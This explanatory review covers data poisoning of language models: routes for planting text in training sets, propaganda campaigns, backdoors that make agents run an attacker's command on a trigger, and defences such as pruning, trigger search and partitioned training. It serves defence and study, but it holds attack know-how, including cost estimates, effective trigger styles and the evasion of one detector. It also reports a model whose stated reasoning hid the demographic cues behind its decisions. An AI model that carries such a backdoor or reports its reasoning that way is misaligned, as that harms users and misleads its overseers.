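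A model can also pass a simple bias test but fail a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions not to discriminate nearly eliminated bias when the prompt contained little else. When they added details about a real company or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic clues changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

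Karvonen and Marks added an alumni network to CVs without names and found that the models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges, whereas Amazon's tool had penalised women's colleges. They reduced this bias by changing the models' internal activity instead of the CVs. Using a separate set of examples, they identified the pattern of activity that distinguished Black from White candidates, then held it at a neutral midpoint while the models judged the CVs. The correction worked for colleges even though they had derived it from names, probably because names and colleges activate the same internal pattern.

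## How hard is it to get poisoned text into a real training set?

Someone able to post on a great many websites could probably get a few hundred poisoned pages into a pretraining set, although most of what they posted would never reach it. Real campaigns have affected what chatbots find when they search the web, but there is much less evidence that any has changed what a model learned in training.

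Most poisoning experiments skip this step, because the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves.

### From web page to training set

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month. A page has to get through several stages before a model trains on it.

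The archive's crawler must first visit the page, which some sites forbid. It saves the page's code without running any scripts, so it misses text that scripts would load in a browser. Another program then extracts the readable text and discards menus and other clutter. Next, simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or from blocked addresses. A language filter keeps the languages the developer wants, and a small classifier scores the quality of what is left. Developers also delete duplicates, and some have a language model rewrite the remaining pages in cleaner prose.

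Some planted text never reaches a training set because the web crawler doesn't save it. Anyone can buy advertising space on thousands of sites, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because scripts load the advertisements after the page opens. The same thing happened to Glassbridge, a group of websites that spread Chinese state media under other names. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's research lab DFRLab, found that the crawler had archived many of these pages without their articles.

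### How many planted comments survive?

Comments are a more promising route because they are usually part of the page's code. Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl for comment sections. They replaced the comments in the saved copies with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real sites. They then ran the pages through the extraction program and filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training set. The table applies the survival rates they measured to 100,000 crawled pages.

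| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The result is about 0.13% of crawled pages (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). Deleting duplicate documents made no difference, probably because each comment was on a different page.

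Whether a page passes the filters depends mostly on the rest of the page rather than its comments. Pages with their original comments passed all the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate did not rise significantly.

They point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished set. The 0.13% is also not the share of tokens that would be poisoned, because a comment is usually a small part of its page.

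### What the estimate of 192,000 attempts assumes

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, getting *n* poisoned pages into the final set takes about *n*/*p* attempts. For the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor, that is

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 192,000.

Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

An attempt here means a page picked at random from the crawl. Since 96.6% of those pages have no comments, only about 6,500 of the 192,000 attempts would end in a posted comment.

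But the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments. In a separate count from the same crawl, only 23% of such pages let people comment without an account. If an attacker could use only those, 250 documents would take about 850,000 attempts. Spam filters and moderators would raise that number further, but saved pages don't show how often they would block or remove an attacker's comments.

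The crawler would also have to visit each page after the comment appeared and before anyone deleted it. The survival rates come from one open set of filters. The large AI companies may use different crawlers and filters, so their rates could be higher or lower.

A larger problem is that comments differ from the 250 documents in length and content. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, hundreds of them random, while a 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens of ordinary English. Graf and colleagues did not test whether 250 comments could plant a backdoor.

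Rewriting would remove most backdoors. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased poisoned pages, gibberish attacks survived on 1.2% of them and the trigger for a jailbreak (an attack that makes a model answer harmful requests) survived on 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived on 65.3%, because a paraphrase preserves a text's meaning and a false claim depends only on meaning.

### Would the surviving comments change a model?

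Graf and colleagues tested poison that favoured one company over another, for example by claiming that Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with poison, then measured how often each model gave the company favoured by the poison the higher probability. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% at a poison rate of 0.001%, and 71.5% at 0.1%.

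Most of the effect disappeared after clean fine-tuning. The largest poisoned models then favoured the company 53.6% to 54.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. With only 20 test pairs for each of three rivalries, a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, but the two largest kept less than 15%.

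The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so its lowest dose, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At a survival rate of 0.13%, getting that many comments into the training set would take about 8 million attempts. A larger training set would probably require more.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Earlier work had found two narrower routes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten image collections distributed as links, most of them with captions. Developers download the images themselves, sometimes years after the links were collected. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what developers download from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images.

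The researchers bought a few of these domains and served no images from them. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private test, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The other route was Wikipedia. Its volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a false edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, but estimated from past records that an attacker could get false text into the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure well below that.

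Six of the ten image collections now come with hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Three collections that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from one older collection that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Carlini and colleagues also warned Wikipedia and suggested taking snapshots of articles in random order or holding the snapshots back for review.

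Common Crawl is harder to protect. It stores the pages themselves, so a site's later change of owner can't alter an old copy. But nobody vouched for the pages when Common Crawl saved them, so there is no trusted original to compare them with.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison two of the collections, and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a reseller who was showing advertisements.

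### Russian propaganda in the crawl

The Pravda network is the most closely studied real campaign. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper by developers who removed the network from their training data, describes more than 190 pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites mostly republish state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Such low traffic is one reason researchers suspect the operators are targeting AI models, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

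Pages from the Pravda network have reached Common Crawl, a web archive used as a source of training data. DFRLab found about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages there by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. It could not test whether any model had learned from them, because the training data for the open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, ends in December 2023.

DFRLab tested older propaganda instead. It gave Llama the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and Llama wrote the rest almost word for word. The article repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived the page at least 17 times that year. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a website run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of them.

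Llama had no web page to read, so this is evidence about its training. It shows that Llama memorised an article, but doesn't show that it would repeat the claim to someone who asked about the laboratories.

DFRLab says Pravda's presence in the crawl will "almost certainly" skew future models, and cites the 250-document result. The comparison is misleading because that result concerned a backdoor, whereas many of Pravda's claims compete with accurate reporting on the same events. Their effect also depends on how many of the 40,000 pages remain after filtering. The sites copy so much that deleting duplicates may remove a good part of their text.

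The balance of accurate and false reporting could be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched FineWeb, a family of public training sets, for state media of all kinds and found that they made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. State media reports are not always false, but when they are, there may be little other text to contradict them.

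### What audits of chatbots measure

Most of the alarm about Pravda comes from tests of finished chatbots. Many chatbots can search the web and copy text from the pages they find into the model's prompt, so a false page can change an answer without changing the model's weights. Blocking the page in the search tool removes that error, but a false claim learned in training stays in the model wherever it runs.

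NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the first large test in March 2025. The Decoder reports that the test used 15 false stories from the network. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) repeated some of NewsGuard's questions and added others in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. GDI, a group that studies disinformation, chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, checked which sources AI search assistants cited during Latvia's parliamentary election. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe an automated audit with 6,000 questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine.

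| Audit | Systems and answers | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 chatbots | Repeated a false story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| GDI | 2 models, 128 answers each | Repeated a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 4 assistants, 18,263 answers | Cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
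| Greene and Shapiro | 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the studies asking different questions. Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 answers, and almost all of those answers were to questions about details that only Pravda had covered. They call such gaps in coverage data voids. If no reputable source covers a story, a search can return only the sites that do. GDI asked about this kind of topic. Greene and Shapiro, by contrast, found that agreement with Kremlin narratives fell further on ordinary questions about Ukraine.

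The audits also measure different things. An assistant can cite a hostile source to rebut it, and only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for combining claims the chatbot repeated with claims it flagged as disinformation, and for not publishing all its questions. Their own audit used only 13 questions, asked repeatedly.

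They conclude that their results reflect gaps in information, not manipulation. That distinction may be too simple because, as GDI argues, a campaign can create a gap by inventing a story that nobody else has reason to cover. The same gap would also help a false claim influence a model during training.

The audits provide very little evidence about training. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences between languages mainly to how assistants retrieve sources, and GDI also describes search and retrieval. No audit in the table compared a model trained on Pravda's pages with a matched control.

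### Poison Fountain and the rabies story

Poison Fountain, a campaign that opponents of AI started in January 2026, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead AI companies' crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty code. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the organisers want to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. He adds that nobody yet knows how many sites will take part or how easily companies can filter out the code, and he gives no evidence of a damaged model. Damaging a model broadly also seems difficult, judging by how little harm random text does, although faulty code resembles useful code more closely than gibberish resembles English.

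Members of r/poisonai, a forum on Reddit, write false stories for AI systems to pick up. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that the forum has 46,000 followers. Some posts claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after JD Vance bit him, and for a time the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated this claim to users. Reddit has not acted against the forum because it regards the posts as satire.

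The timing suggests that DuckDuckGo's AI retrieved the story from search results, although AdNews writes that its model absorbed it. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported the error on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo uses models already trained by companies such as Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, and its summaries draw on search results. One of those companies is very unlikely to have collected the posts, trained a model on them and released it in that time. The forum may still affect later models if its posts enter their training data, but this case provides no evidence of that.

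### Has anyone poisoned a deployed model?

No one has yet tied any of these campaigns to a backdoor, a false answer or a general loss of quality that came from training. DFRLab's test of Llama comes closest, showing that state propaganda got through a large company's filters and into a released model's weights.

A convincing test would switch off web search and ask the model about false claims published before its training cutoff, then ask the same questions of a matched control model trained without the campaign's pages. Outsiders can often question the original model this way, but building the control requires the training data and the money to train a second model.

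The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because few developers publish their training data and Pravda's large-scale entry into Common Crawl is recent. A backdoor would be even harder to find, since the audits use ordinary questions and would reveal it only if a question happened to contain the trigger.

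## What removes or contains the damage once poisoned text has been trained on?

Clean post-training removes some effects of poisoned pretraining text but not others. It seems to work best when its examples contradict what the model learned from the poison, but a developer who doesn't know about the poison has no reason to include such examples. Other remedies help against particular kinds of corruption. The only one with a mathematical guarantee takes a lot of computation.

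### Does clean post-training remove the poison?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into assistants, first by fine-tuning on demonstrations and then by preference training. The attack on each poisoned model had one of four aims.

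| Aim of the poison | Trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, which may hold private text | Yes | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Prefer one product, or one false claim, over the alternative | No | Survived |

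An attack counted as having "survived" if the poisoned model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, even if the attack did not work every time.

The gradient account suggests why the third aim failed. Post-training included many harmful requests followed by safe answers, which trained the models directly against the planted behaviour. It had no examples that trained them against producing gibberish after a phrase that never appears in clean text. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation for the failure, that their models were too weak to learn such a complex pattern. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, so post-training had not removed all of the poison's effects.

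In earlier "sleeper agent" experiments, safety training failed to remove backdoors that researchers had fine-tuned into a model. Those backdoors came from a large amount of malicious data added after pretraining, which may have made them harder to remove.

The fourth result needs some caution because Graf and colleagues found that most of a planted preference for one company disappeared after clean fine-tuning, although they tested only three rivalries. The two teams used different poison, models and post-training data, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

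### An agent that keeps a planted action

Hu and colleagues failed to plant a backdoor in an agent with 250 poisoned documents, but succeeded with much more poisoned text. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then trained the models to work as command-line agents, using clean demonstrations, clean preference data and finally reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

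They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, and the other was ordinary-looking text that could turn up in a user's own request. The table shows how often the agents performed the planted action after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs. As well as the rate per try, the researchers counted the prompts on which the action appeared at least once in 32 tries, because an attacker may get many chances.

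| Weights | Ordinary-looking trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary-looking trigger, per try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rate was 0.0% for every model on ordinary prompts. It was at most 0.06% per try on the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed. Unpoisoned models never performed the action, with or without a trigger.

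The successes in the 32-try tests were concentrated on certain prompts and in certain runs. If every prompt in every run had been equally vulnerable, a success rate of 10.9% per try would have produced at least one success on more than 97% of prompts. The actual figure was 51.9%. For the model with 1.7 billion weights, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor easier to see. In the largest model, the 32-try rate for the ordinary-looking trigger averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Hu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning taught the model the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, which let it act on the association it had picked up in pretraining. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

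The style of the poisoned text mattered even more than the size of the model. The figures above come from the more effective of two styles. With the other style, the 4-billion-weight model performed the action on only 3.2% of prompts containing the ordinary-looking trigger and almost never on those containing the rare one. So even when post-training removes one attack, a differently written attack with the same aim may survive.

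### How much more poison did the agent need?

Hu and colleagues trained each agent on 100 million tokens of poison, a poisoning rate of 0.1%. That is about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used in their gibberish experiments.

Document counts are misleading in this comparison because the agent study's documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the gibberish study. The five runs in which 250 documents had no effect on the finished agent therefore contained only about 50,000 tokens of poison each, about an eighth of the amount that planted the gibberish behaviour.

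A fairer comparison is the run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, in a training set of 100 billion. The 4-billion-weight agent performed the planted action on 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger, counting 32 tries. The figure was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 20.0% with the full dose in the same series. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers attribute the lower rate at 50,000 documents than at 2,500 to chance. Two smaller models trained on 2,500 documents with the ordinary-looking trigger never performed the action after the last stage of training.

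So this behaviour probably needs far more poison than gibberish does. Clean post-training alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because gibberish survived it in Zhang and colleagues' experiments at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. But the agents' post-training was longer and included reinforcement learning, which the earlier assistants didn't have. The two studies also counted success differently, since almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, while the agent had to produce one particular command.

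Nobody has tested enough doses between 500,000 and 100 million tokens to say where the attack starts to work reliably, so the factor of 240 is not a threshold. One run suggests a much lower figure. In that run, a model with 1.7 billion weights was trained on 50,000 poisoned documents, or about 10 million tokens, in a smaller training set. It performed the action on 20.8% of prompts with the rare trigger, while models of the same size trained on ten times as much poison averaged 4.0%.

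These experiments also don't show whether a harder behaviour needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training text. The training set stayed at 100 billion tokens in the main series, so the number and the share fell together. Souly and colleagues found that simpler behaviours need a near-constant number of poisoned documents. The same may be true of harder behaviours, with a higher number, but testing this would require varying the amount of clean text separately.

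### Deleting the poison and training again

Deleting poisoned text from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. The developer has to retrain the model or go back to a copy saved before the poison appeared. If the poison is scattered through the data, even an early copy will have been trained on some of it. Continuing pretraining on clean data weakens a backdoor only slowly.

How much filtering the data and retraining helps depends on the kind of corruption. Suppose an attacker got 5,000 of the gibberish documents into a training set. A filter that removes 90% of them leaves 500, which is still enough to plant the backdoor. One that removes 98% leaves 100, which wasn't enough in the experiments. For a false fact, by contrast, the benefit grows gradually as the filter removes more. If the data contains 1,000 false statements about something and 1,000 true ones, removing 90%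 of the false ones lowers their share from 50% to 9%.

Filters also have to find very rare text. At a poison rate of 0.0005%, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean text flags about 2,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one. A developer can discard 1% of a dataset without much loss, but nobody could check the flagged text by hand to learn what the attacker was after.

Whether a filter can catch poisoned text depends on what the text contains. Zhang and colleagues think that filters for unpredictable text might catch gibberish and filters for toxic text might catch some harmful dialogues, but that most filters would miss biased product comparisons, which read like normal English. The more effective style of poison in the agent study also lacked obvious marks that a filter could detect.

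### Correcting the model

Fine-tuning on corrections takes less compute than retraining from scratch. It can work when the developer knows what to correct, as it did against the switch to German that Souly and colleagues planted. Even then the repair can be incomplete, as it was when Tian and Rizoiu retrained models on true capitals. The models gave the right answers again but still failed at decisions that depended on those answers.

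General remedies seem to help less. Alber and colleagues tried three common ones on poisoned medical models with 4 billion weights. They put an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine before each prompt, supplied a relevant abstract from a database of 23 million, and fine-tuned a model for ten passes over 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful text, but the evidence is weak. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies were unlikely to work, and the test with abstracts used only about 30 prompts. The fine-tuning questions covered medicine in general, so few of them may have contradicted the planted claims.

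Developers can try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In latent adversarial training, they disturb the model's internal activity in ways that bring out bad behaviour, and train the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of hidden threats to AI agents, reports that a targeted version of this method removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested. The developer still has to know what kind of bad behaviour to train against.

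Pruning removes part of a network, on the assumption that a backdoor occupies fewer weights than general ability and so should be destroyed first. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on about 800 models that they had poisoned during fine-tuning. For backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads lowered the average attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type of layer lowered it to 7%. Pruning therefore weakened these backdoors without fully removing them, and the models kept only about three-quarters of their MMLU score.

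Pruning did not weaken backdoors that made an answer's tone negative before it damaged the model's general ability. At 50% pruning, attack success and MMLU scores both fell substantially. At 90%, MMLU scores dropped to chance, but attack success rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%. It may have risen because the language model judging tone counted some of the broken text as negative.

A lower attack success rate doesn't prove that a backdoor has gone. An agent could stop carrying out the malicious action but still recognise the trigger, and later training might then bring the action back. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to check for this. The researchers planted a harmless phrase that the agent writes when it recognises the trigger, and measured the phrase separately from the action. If the phrase still appears after cleaning but the action doesn't,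 the agent still recognises the trigger and has only stopped acting on it.

### Searching a model for a trigger

A developer who found the trigger could train against it or block it. Hughes and colleagues tested how well a search for the trigger works when the searcher has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

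The simplest way to find a trigger is to try many candidate strings. One test added each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and among the top three in 17. Methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

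The researchers always put the true trigger among the look-up's candidates. The paper's abstract therefore overstates what a developer could expect when it concludes that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Testing 24,000 single tokens takes 3.6 million prompts, and testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion. A trigger that is a date or a subject of conversation may not be on any list of candidates.

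A high rank can also be weak evidence that a string is the real trigger. In one model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another case, 344 other strings worked better than the real one. Hughes and colleagues could rule out most of these false triggers with a second measurement, which estimates how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depends on both its weights and the exact input. True triggers weakened this dependence more than most jailbreaks did.

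Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, lets the suspect model write freely and looks for memorised pieces of the poisoned text in the output, so it needs no list of candidates. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models. It was less reliable when the planted behaviour was to write insecure code, which can take many forms.

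When a backdoor's trigger isn't a fixed string, text the model writes freely provides little evidence of the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this approach on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 passages related to the planted behaviour, though a score based on comparison with a second model made that passage stand out.

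*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another approach, a statistic that picks out one of the trigger's tokens from the weights alone, without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of the 16 for which an attacker had adapted the fine-tuning to evade it. That evasion requires control of the training procedure, so someone who can only plant text couldn't use it. But the successes also come from fine-tuning, and it is an open question whether a few hundred poisoned documents among billions would be as detectable in the weights.

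None of these searches can find false facts, because a false fact has no trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes this point about poisoned coding models, and looks for flaws in the code the models write instead of looking for triggers.

### Checking what the model writes

Checking a model's output can stop a false answer from reaching the user, though it doesn't change the model. The medical check by Alber and colleagues compares answers with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as "this drug may treat that disease". Their graph held 416,302 relationships between 21,706 medical concepts.

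To start the check, GPT-4 breaks a passage into short claims, each made up of two concepts and the relationship between them. A small language model then matches each part to the closest entry in the database, for example "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". If the database contains the resulting relationship, the claim passes. Otherwise, the program marks it as false. The rule is reversed for claims with a "not". "Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" passes because the database doesn't list aspirin as a treatment for it.

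The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Those figures look good partly because about 71% of the test passages were harmful, a share implied by the two figures and the reported accuracy of 78.1%. In 1,000 such passages, about 715 would be harmful and the check would catch 657 of them. It would also flag about 161 of the 285 harmless ones, or 56%.

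In normal use, harmful answers should be much rarer. If 5% of passages were harmful and the check performed as before, only about 8% of the flagged passages would be harmful, so doctors might soon learn to ignore the warnings. The share of harmful passages caught can also be misleading on its own. With a second database, which recognised only about 11% of true relationships, the check caught a slightly higher share, 94.5%, because it flagged nearly everything.

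A better database would reduce the false alarms. But the method suits only subjects where somebody has already listed the accepted facts, and it will mark a true discovery as false until the database includes it. Its great advantage is that it works the same way whether an error was planted, came from an honest mistake in the training data, or was made up by the model.

The equivalent for an agent is to check its actions. Whatever the trigger, a planted command does harm only when the agent runs it. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with as few permissions as possible, and asking a person to confirm risky operations. This limits the harm even if nobody finds the backdoor, but it doesn't protect a user who believes a false answer.

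### Splitting the data among many models

Partitioned training limits in advance how much damage a given number of poisoned examples can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method for image classifiers. The developer divides the training data into parts that share no examples, then trains one model on each part. The models vote on every answer. A poisoned example can corrupt at most one model, so it can change at most one vote.

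Suppose 11 models vote on a picture, with eight for "cat" and three for "dog". If an attacker corrupts two of the "cat" models and makes them vote "dog", "cat" still wins by six to five. With three, "dog" wins by six to five. The answer is therefore safe against any two poisoned examples, whatever they contain. In general, if the leading answer has *V*₁ votes and the next has *V*₂, the result can't change with *k* poisoned examples as long as

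*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1.

The factor of two is there because each corrupted model can move a vote from the leader to the runner-up. In the example, 8 − 3 = 5, so *k* is 2.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples on handwritten digits, but against only nine on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Models trained on small parts of a harder dataset make more mistakes and disagree more often, which narrows the margins.

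*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to language models. A written answer is harder to protect than a label, because changing one token changes the context for every token after it. The models therefore vote on one token at a time, and all continue from the winning token. Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish a guarantee that the answer won't change at all from a guarantee that an attacker can't produce one particular harmful answer. The second is often more useful, since many different wordings are harmless.

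In their largest test, a model had to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each. For the typical request, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a different tool. This is almost the most that 500 voting models can provide, because when all of them agree, the margin is 500 and the formula gives *k* = 249.

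The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one graphics processor ran all the models in turn. A version that fine-tuned only the last three layers was about six times faster, but its accuracy fell to 54% and its typical tolerance to 163 examples.

Voting can also help when the guarantee doesn't apply. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference-training dataset using the attack from *POISONBENCH*, which makes models mention a chosen name. They compared a single model with 20 models that each trained on a twentieth of the data. In the worst case for the single model, voting cut attack success from 48.9% to 5.7%. With so much poison, every part contains some, so the formula gives no guarantee. Voting probably still worked because each model saw the same poison rate but only a twentieth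 of the poisoned examples. If learning a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, as it did in fine-tuning, each model may have seen too few.

The guarantee covers only the data that the developer divides. In these experiments, the developer divided only the post-training data, and all the models started from the same pretrained model. If that model's pretraining text had contained a backdoor, every voter would have had it too. Protecting pretraining would mean pretraining each voter separately on its own part of the data. If the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used, 260 billion tokens, were divided into 500 parts, each model would get 520 million tokens, too few to train a capable model.

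Splitting the training data into fewer parts may sometimes be enough. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) reports stronger guarantees from a few robust classifiers than from a very fine division of the data. That result concerns attacks that change only the labels, and very wide networks, which are easier to analyse than a language model.

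Partitioning also can't correct an error that is common in the data. If a popular myth or a biased hiring record appears in every part, the models will give the same wrong answer, and the formula will still produce a large margin.

### Why broad benchmarks miss localised damage

Poisoning lowers an average test score by the share of questions affected multiplied by the average loss on those questions. If five of the 1,273 questions in a medical licensing test concern a poisoned subject, and the poison turns all five answers from right to wrong, the score falls by 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of a score near 50% on a test of that length is about 1.4 points, so nobody would notice the drop. A backdoor usually affects none of the questions, because none contains the trigger.

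The results match this arithmetic. After pretraining, the poisoned agents with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, and the unpoisoned agent averaged 58.3%. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained to produce gibberish in response to a trigger were indistinguishable from clean models on prompts without it.

Hughes and colleagues found a partial exception in TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Their backdoored models averaged within about 2.5 points of clean ones across four benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA some differed by up to 10 points. Backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests lowered the score, and those that made its tone negative raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. However, a developer can only see a shift by comparing the model with an otherwise similar one trained without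 the poison. Poison also usually made up 10% of these models' fine-tuning data, far more than an attacker could expect to get into pretraining data.

### What a targeted audit would have to test

An audit for localised damage has to start from a list of facts that an attacker might want to change or that the training data is likely to get wrong. Auditors should ask about each fact in several wordings and languages, and include tasks that depend on the answer without stating it. Comparing the replies one by one with those of a matched control is much more sensitive than comparing two averages. For a skewed record, such as a history of hiring decisions, paired tests like the CV audits serve the same purpose.

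Testing for backdoors requires a different set of prompts. Candidate triggers should include dates, names and other ordinary text as well as strange strings, because the ordinary-looking trigger was by far the more effective in the agent study. Auditors also have to test the finished system in the format users will see, because the largest model in that study took the planted action much less often before it was trained to work as an agent.

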